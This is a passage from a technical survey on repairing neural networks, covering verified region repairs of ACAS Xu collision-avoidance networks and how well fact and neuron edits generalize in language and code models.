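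Nakagawa and colleagues show the results with the fewest broken test images. They searched for settings that would break none, so the test set probably influenced which settings they chose, and the patches might break a larger share of new images. They warn that preventing new errors on unknown data is inherently difficult.

Putting more emphasis on preserved answers reduced both new errors and repairs, as expected. But doubling the sample of correct images from 500 to 1,000 unexpectedly increased the number of new errors. The fitness function uses the share of sampled images that stay correct, so each broken image lowered a candidate's score half as much in the larger sample. In the third experiment, they tried selecting 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights. Patches to 32 weights broke the fewest images, fewer even than patches to 16.

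### Combining the old and new networks

Another remedy keeps the patch unchanged and checks the patched network against the original by combining their outputs. You et al. tested five ways to do this. Soft voting averages the two networks' confidences. Hard voting takes the answer they agree on or, if they disagree, the answer of the more confident network. The other three methods also estimate how reliable each network's confidence is. Two do this by adding noise to the input or randomly switching off units, and the third rescales the confidences using labelled test data.

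They tried these on five repairs and show the results for Apricot on the face classifier. Combining the networks reduced the negative flip rate, the attack success rate and the fairness gap, while accuracy stayed relatively high. They report similar trends for the other four.

Soft voting can also undo a good repair. The original SqueezeNet was 99% confident that the fox squirrel was a sea lion, so it gave "squirrel" at most 1%. For "squirrel" to win a soft vote, the patched network would have to be more than 98% confident in it. Soft voting therefore tends to preserve the errors that the old network made most confidently.

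Soft and hard voting require both networks to run on every input, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size. Estimating reliability with noise takes more runs, and rescaling needs labelled data. You et al. add that these methods treat symptoms, not causes, since the patched network still contains every error that the combination hides.

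## Testing nearby inputs and whole regions

A region repair comes with a proof that covers every input in a region, such as the infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed that an aircraft controller can receive. The proof does not cover failures outside the region, so researchers have to test for those separately.

### One corrected input and its surroundings

The smallest sufficient repair raises the correct answer's score only until it draws level with the highest wrong score, so its lead is then zero. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, and as long as the runner-up stays the same, the lead at a nearby input *x* is

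lead(*x*) = lead(*x*₀) + *g*·(*x* − *x*₀)

where *x*₀ is the repaired input and *g* lists how fast the lead changes with each number in the input. If lead(*x*₀) is zero, any small step against *g* makes the lead negative again. Half of any tiny ball around the corrected input is then still wrong.

Requiring a lead of 1 may not help much when the input is an image. If the lead changes by 0.1 per unit of brightness in each pixel, then shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.05, each in the direction that reduces the lead, lowers the lead by 3.9.

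*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports a test of nearby inputs on three repaired digit classifiers. The repair set contained 50 to 1,000 adversarial examples, each made from a different image. PRDNN, a repair method that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2021, corrected all of them. It also corrected 22% to 92% of other adversarial versions of the same images, depending on the network and the size of the alterations. But AutoAttack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, found an error close to at least 97.5% of the repaired images in every setting. So a patch can correct most of a sample of nearby failures and still leave at least one near almost every repaired input.

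### How a verifier searches a region

A verifier takes a network, an input region and a set of allowed outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an allowed output. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three results: a proof, a counterexample, and no answer because the verifier ran out of time or its estimates were too loose.

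A small network from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* illustrates the search. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1) + ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The rule requires *y* to stay between 0 and 2. Neither term can exceed 2, so *y* cannot exceed 4, but this bound is too loose to prove the rule. The verifier can split the region at *x*₁ = 0.5 and bound *y* in each half. In the left half, the terms are at most 1.5 and 1, so the bound on *y* is 2.5, which is still too high. After another split at *x*₂ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.5 in the lower quarter and 2 in the upper one, which proves the rule for the whole left half. In the right half, the verifier can find a counterexample at (0.9, 0.9), where *y* is 2.6.

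The first bounds were loose because they ignored that both terms depend on the same inputs. DeepPoly, the verifier that Dong and colleagues use, reduces this problem by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of plain numbers. Splitting becomes impractical with many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, while doing the same for 784 pixels produces more boxes than any computer could check.

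### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers proposed small neural networks to replace the system's several gigabytes of lookup tables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the standard test set as 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five inputs, which give the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

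The networks come with ten safety rules. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. The first attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) gives the second rule in physical units. The rule applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which marks the worst option. A network can obey this rule and still never advise "clear of conflict" there, because the rule only forbids ranking it last.

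### Five-weight patches

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, repaired an ACAS Xu network by changing only five weights. They fixed the speeds and the intruder's heading and varied only the intruder's position. This gave a two-dimensional slice of the input space, which they could divide exactly into the network's linear regions. A typical slice contained 30,000 to 39,000 regions, and computing them took 10 to 13 seconds.

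They found three kinds of suspicious advice on these slices and wrote a patch specification for each. "Pockets" removes small areas of strong turns inside areas of weak turns. "Bands" removes a strip behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. "Symmetry" moves the boundary between strong left and strong right so the two sides match. The specifications also list advice that must stay the same.

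The method turns each specification into a list of constraints at the corners of the linear regions. For any single weight, each constraint holds over some interval of values. The method finds the value that lies in the most intervals, does this for every weight in the layer, and keeps the best single change. It repeats this until it has changed five weights. Each change takes about 5 to 24 seconds.

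They tested each patch on the slice used for the repair and on another slice where both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster. The last two columns of the table show how much the share of violated constraints fell.

| Patch | Constraints met, targeted slice | Constraints met, faster slice | Fall in violations, targeted slice | Fall in violations, faster slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 98% | 57% |
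| Bands | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 95% | 33% |
| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% | 74% | 60% |

The share of constraints met is high almost everywhere, mainly because most constraints already held before the repair, so the fall in violations is more informative. That fall was smaller on the faster slice for all three patches. The bands patch transferred worst, although its shares of constraints met, 99.7% before the repair and 99.8% after, are rounded, so violations could have fallen by anywhere from 0% to 57%. The symmetry patch also created a small area of "strong right" advice on the faster slice, where the network had advised "weak left".

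These percentages are based on corners rather than area, so a part of the slice with many small linear regions counts more than an equally large part with few. The method does not guarantee success, and none of the three patches met every constraint even on its own slice.

### Reducing a region to finitely many points

PRDNN is a provable version of this approach. Sotoudeh and Thakur keep a copy of the original network, which allows a linear program (a standard type of optimization problem) to find the smallest change to one layer that meets all the constraints on a list of points.

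Because the copy determines which units are on, the boundaries between linear regions don't move during the repair, and the output within each region is a linear function of the input. If the outputs at a region's corners are all allowed, and the allowed set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), every output in between is allowed too. The method therefore only has to repair the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

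In their small network with one input, the output falls from −0.5 at *x* = 0.5 to −1 at *x* = 1 and stays there up to *x* = 1.5. Suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 over this range. The key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 counted once for each of the two linear pieces that meet there. Lowering a single weight by 0.2 changes the outputs at these points to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. All three are allowed, and the output is linear between neighboring key points, so every output in the range is allowed too.

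If the linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer's weights can meet the constraints while the same units stay on. With 752 difficult photographs, the method repaired seven of SqueezeNet's ten weight layers, proved that two could not be repaired in this way, and ran out of time on one.

The number of linear regions can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. On networks the size of ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions only on two-dimensional slices, so for a rule about all five inputs, they repaired the network on ten randomly selected slices.

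These are their results for the largest repair set in each of the three tasks. The fine-tuning results for the first two tasks are from the better of two settings.

| Task and method | Held-out failures | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs, PRDNN (best layer) | no suitable test set | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| 752 photographs, fine-tuning | no suitable test set | 13.4 points |
| 100 lines to foggy digits, PRDNN (second layer) | accuracy on fog 19.5% → 62.4% | 2.4 points |
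| 100 lines to foggy digits, PRDNN (last layer) | accuracy on fog 19.5% → 65.5% | 5.9 points |
| 100 lines to foggy digits, fine-tuning | accuracy on fog 19.5% → 79.5% | 3.2 points |
| 10 ACAS Xu slices, PRDNN | 5,176 of 5,466 corrected (94.7%) | 0 of 5,466 broken |
| 10 ACAS Xu slices, fine-tuning | 5,250 of 5,466 corrected (96.0%) | 650 of 5,466 broken |

On the photographs, PRDNN lost much less accuracy than fine-tuning for every repair set size. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the layer with the smallest accuracy loss on the same 500 or so images they used to report that loss, so the loss on new images may be larger.

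On the digits, the better fine-tuning setting corrected more foggy images than either PRDNN repair, and lost less accuracy on clear digits than the last-layer repair. The paper says that fine-tuning generalizes better only with a higher drawdown, but this does not hold against the last-layer repairs with 25, 50 or 100 lines. The other fine-tuning setting did far worse and lost 31.4 points with 100 lines. PRDNN has no step size to choose, and it guarantees correct answers on all 100 lines, which fine-tuning cannot do.

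The aircraft result is the most impressive. PRDNN corrected 94.7% of the held-out counterexamples, leaving 290 wrong, and broke none of the sampled correct points. The proof contributes little to this result because it covers only ten flat slices of a five-dimensional space. The slices have no volume, so a randomly chosen flight situation has zero probability of lying on one, and the evidence for situations outside them is the held-out repair rate.

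The comparison with fine-tuning on this task also favours PRDNN. Fine-tuning used points sampled at random from the slices, and the original network was wrong on only three of them, so it had almost no failures to learn from. A more cautious version of fine-tuning changed only one layer. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected every held-out counterexample and broke fewer than 1% of the correct points. However, it left 10 to 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, more than before the repair.

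### Patching one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* presents REASSURE, a method that builds a separate patch network for each faulty linear region. REASSURE adds weights instead of changing existing ones, so it is an alternative to localized weight repair, but it shows what happens when a patch affects as few inputs as possible.

In the two-input example above, the rule fails in the linear region where both ReLU units are on. There the output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3. A patch *p*(*x*) equal to minus one third of this output brings the range down to 0 to 2. (The patch printed in the paper, −½*x*₁ − ½*x*₂, also lowers the maximum to 2, but it makes the output −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), which breaks the rule.)

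REASSURE confines the patch with a support network *s*(*x*), which equals 1 inside the faulty region and falls to 0 just outside it. The method adds

ReLU(*p* + *Ks* − *K*) − ReLU(−*p* + *Ks* − *K*)

to the original output, where *K* is at least as large as *p* can ever become in either direction. Inside the region, *s* is 1, the two *K* terms cancel and the sum equals *p*. Where *s* is 0, both ReLU units are off and the sum is zero. A setting called γ controls how steeply *s* falls. The paper proves that with a large enough γ, regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same output, and correct regions that touch it stay correct.

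The paper compares REASSURE with PRDNN on HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. The network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaches from the left, but 87 linear regions violated this rule. To measure damage from the repair, the researchers used the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right, which 79 regions satisfied beforehand.

| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE: correct regions broken | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer | REASSURE: accuracy | PRDNN, first layer: accuracy | PRDNN, last layer: accuracy |
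|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 70.5% |

The original accuracy was 97.9%. These figures for PRDNN are much worse than its own ACAS Xu results. One likely reason is the choice of the mirror-image rule, because a patch that makes the network output "strong right" more often overall does the most harm where "strong left" is correct.

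REASSURE's guarantee also limits what it can fix. Regions that do not touch the patch keep their output, so any faulty ones stay faulty. After REASSURE repaired 10 of the 87 faulty regions, the average change in output over the whole area covered by the rule was 0.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.316 for PRDNN's first-layer repair. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 77 faulty regions either method corrected, but REASSURE can't have corrected many if it changed almost nothing there.

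The digit experiment in the same paper shows this more clearly. The network misclassified about 200 of 10,000 test images, and REASSURE repaired 10, 20, 50 or 100 of them. Accuracy on the same 10,000 images rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%, respectively. The repaired images account for the whole gain, so accuracy on the other images was unchanged, to within rounding. After PRDNN repaired 100 images, accuracy fell to 96.1%, so the network classified about 290 fewer of the other images correctly than before the repair.

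Even slight variations of a repaired image can fall outside its linear region. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports that REASSURE corrected at most 10.8% of the other adversarial versions of the repaired digits on the two fully connected networks, and between 3% and 51% on the convolutional network. In the same tests, AutoAttack found a new error near every repaired image.

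REASSURE can also place its patch at a middle layer, where it covers a region of hidden features instead of a region of inputs. Different inputs with similar features receive the same correction, so the patch might correct more held-out failures, but inputs far from the repaired one may change too. In a photograph classifier with an accuracy of 83.1%, repairing 50 images this way reduced accuracy to 81.3%, while repairing them with PRDNN reduced it to 68.9%. The paper does not test whether these patches corrected other failures.

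### Neighbourhoods and whole rules

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* introduces PatchPro, which repairs a network's behaviour on the neighbourhood of an image, meaning every version of the image in which no pixel changes by more than a radius *r*. Each neighbourhood has its own patch network. DeepPoly calculates an upper bound on how far each wrong answer's score can exceed the correct answer's score within the neighbourhood, and training lowers this bound. Once the bound is negative for every wrong answer, the patched network provably classifies every image in the neighbourhood correctly.

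On the digit classifiers, PatchPro repaired every neighbourhood without losing accuracy, and AutoAttack found no errors in them afterwards. On larger image classifiers, PatchPro applies the patches to hidden features and only estimates which features a neighbourhood can produce, so these repairs are not proven.

PatchPro also seems to protect images outside the repair set, but the test gave it information it would lack in use. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, 93.4% and 88.3% of test images withstood attack in every setting, exactly the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. PatchPro selected patches according to the original network's answer on each unaltered image, then kept them for every altered version. In practice, the system would receive only the altered image, which the original network may already misclassify. The paper suggests first detecting such images and recovering their correct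 class with another method, so the overall protection would depend on how well that method works.

The paper also compares five methods on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate the second rule. The repair set contained 500 counterexamples per network, and the test used 5,000 others. Because nobody has labelled the correct advisory for every situation, the last column shows how many outputs changed on a separate set of 5,000 inputs, whether or not the change did harm.

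| Method | What it changes | Held-out counterexamples corrected | Other outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | selected neurons | 95.5% | 13.4% |
| PRDNN | one layer | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| REASSURE | adds patches for linear regions | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| ART | trains the whole network | 100% | 5.2% |
| PatchPro | adds one patch for the whole rule | 100% | 0.0% |

All methods except CARE also corrected every counterexample in the repair set. CARE corrected 95.8%, almost the same as its held-out rate. ART, which uses a verifier's bounds as its training target, changed far fewer outputs than PRDNN, even though it could alter every weight.

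PatchPro's two perfect scores follow largely from its design. It applies its patch, which is as large as the original network, only to inputs that the rule covers. The proof guarantees the correct output for all of these inputs, including every held-out counterexample, and all other inputs still go through the unmodified network. Held-out tests inside a region are therefore unnecessary when a proof covers the whole region.

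The high figures for PRDNN and REASSURE are harder to explain. PRDNN's figure differs from the one in its own paper partly because Sotoudeh and Thakur counted only correct answers that became wrong. REASSURE changed 85.1% of the outputs, which conflicts with its guarantee unless most test inputs lay in or next to patched regions or γ was too small. The formula in the PatchPro paper also compares the highest-scoring outputs, while ACAS Xu issues the lowest-scoring one, so these percentages may not measure changes in the actual advice.

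### Repeating verification and repair

Many methods combine a verifier with an ordinary repair method in a loop. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the repair method adds it to the repair set and adjusts the network until every input in the set is correct, and the verifier searches again. If the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain, the loop ends with a repair that covers the whole region, although each repair used only a finite list of points.

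Dong and colleagues use a version of this loop that first splits the region into small parts. In each part where the proof fails, they take one counterexample, find the unit whose output most affects the violation, and adjust that output until the verifier succeeds. Counterexamples in a small part tend to resemble each other, so fixing one often fixes the rest. This produces a collection of modified networks and a gate that sends each input to the right one. The method succeeded on 98.46% of the ACAS Xu tasks. Across all tasks, the repaired networks gave the same answer as the originals on 97.51% of inputs.

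The loop might also run forever, with a new counterexample after every repair. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when the loop must end. They treat region repair as an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region. Each round of the loop solves a smaller problem with only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far.

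Their results depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. If it always returns the worst violation, the loop must end for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU units, under mild assumptions about the rule. For full neural networks, they proved that the loop can run forever when the input region is unbounded, but they left open the case of bounded regions, which is the one that matters in practice. Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and with such a verifier the loop is not guaranteed to end for any type of model.

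For example, suppose a model computes *x* + *b*, its output must be at least 0 for every *x* from 0 to 1, and *b* starts at −1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, which is at *x* = 0, the repair sets *b* to 0 and the loop ends after one round. If the verifier instead returns the midpoint of the inputs that still fail, the first counterexample is 0.5, and the smallest repair sets *b* to −0.5. The next is 0.25, which sets *b* to −0.25, and so on. The faulty interval halves in every round but never disappears. Requiring each repaired output to be at least 0.01 would end this loop after a few rounds, because *b* would rise above zero.

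Boetius and colleagues never saw a loop fail to end in their experiments, which included ACAS Xu networks. Verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample were usually faster overall, even though they don't guarantee that the loop will end. Programs that search for counterexamples but can't prove there are none sped up some repairs further, though the last round still needs a verifier.

### Controllers in a closed loop

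A safety rule for ACAS Xu covers the network's advice at a single moment. In flight, each advisory changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the network's next input. A proof that every advisory obeys the rule does not show that a sequence of advisories prevents a collision. Preventing a collision also depends on how the aircraft move and whether the rule is strict enough.

One way to check a sequence of control steps is to calculate every state that the controller can reach in one step, then every state reachable from those, and so on. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this in 2019 for three simple controllers, with a limit of one hour each. For a controller that balances a pendulum, they found no violation in the first 50 steps, but at step 51, after about half an hour, they found a starting state from which the pendulum falls below the horizontal. They verified 25 steps for a quadcopter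 controller and 13 for a satellite controller before the hour ran out, so either could still fail later. A proof that covers any number of steps requires a set of safe states that the controller can never leave.

A repaired controller steers into different states than the original did, so a test set drawn from the original's flights may miss them. Changing the weights can also invalidate any earlier proof about the controller's behavior over a sequence of steps. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that researchers had already proved collision avoidance in a closed loop for HCAS, the type of network used in the REASSURE experiment. That experiment measured accuracy and compliance with two rules, but not whether the repaired controller still avoided collisions over time.

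Few recent results fill this gap. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) continues the work on controllers and reports the combined time for repair and verification. The comparison of 35 ACAS Xu networks gives both repair rates on held-out inputs and proofs over regions, but only for single advisories.

Engineers can also use a safety net instead of repairing the weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a method that divides the input space into boxes and tries to verify the network in each one. Where verification fails, the system stores the original lookup-table entries and uses them instead of the network's answer. In an earlier study of horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up more memory than the stored entries.

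## Testing local repairs in language models

Repairs of language models often start from a single prompt and its desired answer. The prompt may be a question about a company's founder, or a coding task whose solution must work with the current version of a library. The held-out failures are other prompts that the same correction should fix. They may be rewordings of the original, questions about consequences of the corrected fact, or different tasks that depend on it.

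Asking about the consequences of a corrected fact tests a repair more strictly than rewording the original question. Suppose an engineer corrects the name of a company's founder in a model. The model should then give the new name when asked a reworded question about who founded the company, and it should name the new founder's college when asked where the founder studied. A repair that only makes the model produce the new name more often passes the first test but fails the second.

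### Editing a single fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, the fact-editing method that Verma and colleagues later tested across languages. The weight table *W* that it changes is in the feed-forward network of one layer and turns a list of features *k* into an output *Wk*. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, give the formula:

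*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *k*\* is the list of features at the last word fragment of a subject such as "Microsoft". The target *v*\* is an output that leads the model to the new answer, and *C* describes how features vary together in ordinary text. The change is a rank-one matrix, a single column multiplied by a single row. It can alter every weight in the table but does not change any other table.

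For a different prompt, with features *k* at its subject, the edit makes the same change multiplied by (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)·*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)·*k*\*. This factor is the overlap between the two prompts, adjusted for common features. It should be fairly close to 1 for most questions about Microsoft, because *k* depends mainly on the company's name and much less on what the question asks. The edit should therefore push the model towards the new answer on all of these questions.

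Zhang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called EVOKE. One example edit changes the model's answer for the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. After ROME's edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.3% of rewordings. The table shows the results for four kinds of question to which the new answer is wrong.

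| Example question | Probability of the new answer, before → after | Correct answer more probable than the new one, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27% → 41.03% | 94.2% → 34.9% |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63% → 54.15% | 80.4% → 6.8% |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31% → 2.51% | 84.3% → 79.6% |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.60% → 26.13% | 64.8% → 32.6% |

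As the formula predicts, the edit did the most damage to answers to other questions about its subject, Microsoft. Answers to questions about other companies' founders hardly changed unless the prompt also mentioned the edited fact. Ordinary fine-tuning caused wider damage, raising the new answer's probability to 56.5% on questions like the one about Amazon.

The edit also had some of its intended consequences. On questions like the one about the founder's university, the probability of the correct answer rose from 5.2% to 18.0%, but the probability of the new answer rose more.

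Zhang and colleagues added rewordings to the repair set for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. This improved the results on held-out rewordings but worsened them on all the other tests. Adding other facts about the same subject improved the results on all four kinds of question, presumably because these examples penalize a patch that gives the new answer whenever the subject appears.

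They also developed a method that makes the edited model behave more like the original model with the new fact in its prompt. Combined with ROME, it reduced the new answer's probability on consequence questions from 41.0% to 11.1%. The new answer remained the more probable one on 96.3% of rewordings. But on other questions about the same subject, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in only 28.4% of cases, down from 80.4% before any edit.

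### Realistic questions

An edited model can assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one and still write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 1,000 simultaneous edits with MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 51.5% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, but the model wrote the new answer without the old one in only 1.8%.

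Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing under more realistic conditions. They collected 19,249 questions from three public datasets and tried to correct each one that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, starting from the original weights each time. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but the six methods in this test averaged 38.5%. GRACE and WISE, which add new components and leave the existing weights unchanged, succeeded on 1.2% and 21.6% of the questions. The other four methods, which change existing weights, averaged 52%, and one of them, ROME, reached 58.5%.

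Earlier tests made the task easier in two main ways. When they scored each word of an answer, they gave the model the correct words before it, even if the model would have written different ones. This practice, called teacher forcing, hides errors that would otherwise build up. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that one wrong word fragment can divert everything the model writes after it. The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one.

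Yang and colleagues measured both effects on Llama-3-8b, using prompts with task instructions. Teacher forcing raised ROME's score from 85.1% to 93.0%, and cutting off the answers raised it from 55.6% to 78.3%. Without the cut-off, edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Part of the gap between 96% and 38.5% therefore comes from models that produce the new fact but then keep generating text.

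Edited models can also write the new answer but fail to pick it from a list. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and the new answer. After edits with a method called RLEdit, the model wrote the exact new answer in 72.5% of cases but chose it in only 41.9%. The unedited model had already chosen it in 33.7%. With AlphaEdit, the two rates were almost the same, at 78.0% and 79.4%.

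Gu and colleagues conclude that some methods teach a model to reproduce an answer without replacing what it had stored. The edits may also have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general, which would lower the same score. Either way, RLEdit's success on the edited prompts did not carry over to another task that depends on the same facts.

### Many edits in succession

Errors in a deployed model appear one at a time, so edits accumulate in the same weights. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another to each of three models. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three, and the models kept almost none of their answers to unrelated questions. A fine-tuning method did better, with success rates of 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9%, but it preserved at most 20.4% of the unrelated answers. In a smaller test with MEMIT, the first 20 edits worked well until later edits overwrote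 them.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to how large the edited weights can grow. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is computed without accounting for the earlier ones. They grow with the logarithm of that number if each edit is constrained to preserve the earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit. If a method solves for all the edits together, the limit doesn't depend on their number. After 10,000 edits, the factors in these three limits are 10,000, about 10 and 1.

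Solving for everything again after each edit would be slow, so they derived an update that gives the same result in one layer:

*W*(new) = *W* + λ(*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ*A*⁻¹

The term *v* − *Wk* is the part of the new fact's target that the current weights do not produce. The matrix *A* sums the products of features from ordinary text and from every edit so far, and λ sets how strongly the edits count.

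In their tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, while the new update worked up to 10,000. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the success rate on the edited prompts fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. These figures start at 1,000 edits, so they leave out any earlier damage. The weights also kept growing in practice, with the size of one edited table rising from 170 to 212 over the same range.

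Stable edits still generalized poorly on one of the two datasets. On CounterFact, a standard collection of invented facts, the edited model gave the new answer to 54.4% of rewordings after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000. On the other dataset, ZsRE, the rates were 89.1% and 84.5%. A method can keep a model stable through thousands of edits even if many of them work only for the wording in the repair set.

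Other researchers have found other ways to delay the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to damage in the dominant directions of the weight tables and reports that protecting those directions helps for up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines several long-lasting methods that share a normalization step and reports that performance collapsed at once without it.

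Edits also become less effective when the same fact is edited repeatedly. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 correct facts, replaced them with false ones, then inserted the correct ones again. With AlphaEdit, the model answered 79.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8%, below the unedited model's 33.7%. Restoring a saved copy of the weights is therefore a safer way to undo an edit than making a second edit.

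### Repairing neurons in code models

Code models need similar repairs when a library changes and they keep writing calls to the old version. MINT, the method in *Neuron Patching*, works on one wrong token (a word fragment) at a time. It ranks neurons in the feed-forward networks, which RepTran also repairs, by how much they contribute to the wrong token. It then tries a patch on each of the top ten and prioritizes the one that most reduces the wrong token's lead over the right one. Patching a single neuron is usually enough.

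To measure generalization, the researchers built 450 test cases in 15 groups, such as assignment operators and loop keywords. They repaired one case at a time and checked the effect on cases in the same group and in other groups. Within the same group, accuracy on the new token rose by 67.5 percentage points in CodeGen-2B, 47.6 in StarCoder2-3B and 27.3 in CodeLlama-7B. In the other groups, the corresponding changes were 15.6, 5.8 and 5.3 points.

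The researchers also chose candidate neurons at random. These patches consistently corrected the failure they were made for, but raised accuracy on related cases by less than one point. Success on the repair set was therefore no evidence that a patch would generalize. The random patches also had almost no effect on unrelated cases, so MINT's ranking may mainly select neurons with more influence.

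MINT's benchmark pairs a usual token such as "return" with three replacements, "break", "pass" and "yield", and counts a repair as general if the patched model also produces the replacement in similar code. EVOKE counts this kind of spreading as an error. Real code needs "return" in some places and "break" in others, so MINT's results show how far a change spreads but not whether the patched model uses the new token only where it belongs.

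There is little evidence on successive repairs. MINT repairs the wrong tokens in a line of code one after another, and *Neuron Patching* gives three examples from StarCoder2-3B. In one, every repair succeeded. In another, MINT corrected two of three wrong tokens. In the third, it corrected them all, but the patched model then wrote an underscore where it had correctly written a slash before. MINT starts each new line from the original model, so these examples don't show what hundreds of accumulated repairs would do.

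In *Mind the Gaps* (October 2026), the same researchers, Gu, Zhang and colleagues, questioned the assumption that the neurons blamed for a failure are the ones to patch. They used 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks that depend on changed library functions. For a third of these tasks, they computed a patch for each of three code models. Each patch corrected all the failing tokens and could change every neuron in the selected layers. They then compared the neurons that contributed most to the patch with those ranked as contributing most to the failure.

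The two rankings were moderately correlated (0.37 to 0.53), but their top neurons overlapped little. By the measure used for RepTran and ArachneW, the overlap averaged 0.15 to 0.20 and never exceeded 0.29 in the 1,332 combinations of task and model. With an overlap of 0.18, two lists of 100 neurons share about 30. Unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.02, so blame helps identify neurons that can carry a patch but is far from sufficient. A neuron ranks high for blame if it is active and already pushes the output strongly towards or away from the right token. To carry a patch, it mainly has to be active on the failing tokens and largely inactive on ordinary text, because the patch can change the direction in which the neuron pushes the output.

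Their own repair method, ASTRA, still selects neurons by blame, but it calculates one joint patch for all the failing tokens. The repair uses a description of the new function, one task and a reference solution. The test rewords the same task and omits the description. On average over three models and both languages, the models' code passed all its tests in 20.1% of cases before repair, 48.4% after repair with STAR (an improved version of MINT) and 66.7% after repair with ASTRA.

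LoRA averaged 35.8%. It ran for only ten steps and barely improved the smallest model, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

Correcting the tokens one by one reduced ASTRA's success by 34.2 points, because each correction disturbed the others. Requiring the right token to lead by one logit instead of five reduced it by 31.4 points. A narrow lead holds on the repair prompt, but rewording the prompt can easily erase it, much as slightly altering an image can erase a classifier's narrow lead. ASTRA normally fits the patch to four wordings of the repair prompt, and fitting it to only one reduced success by 6.5 points.

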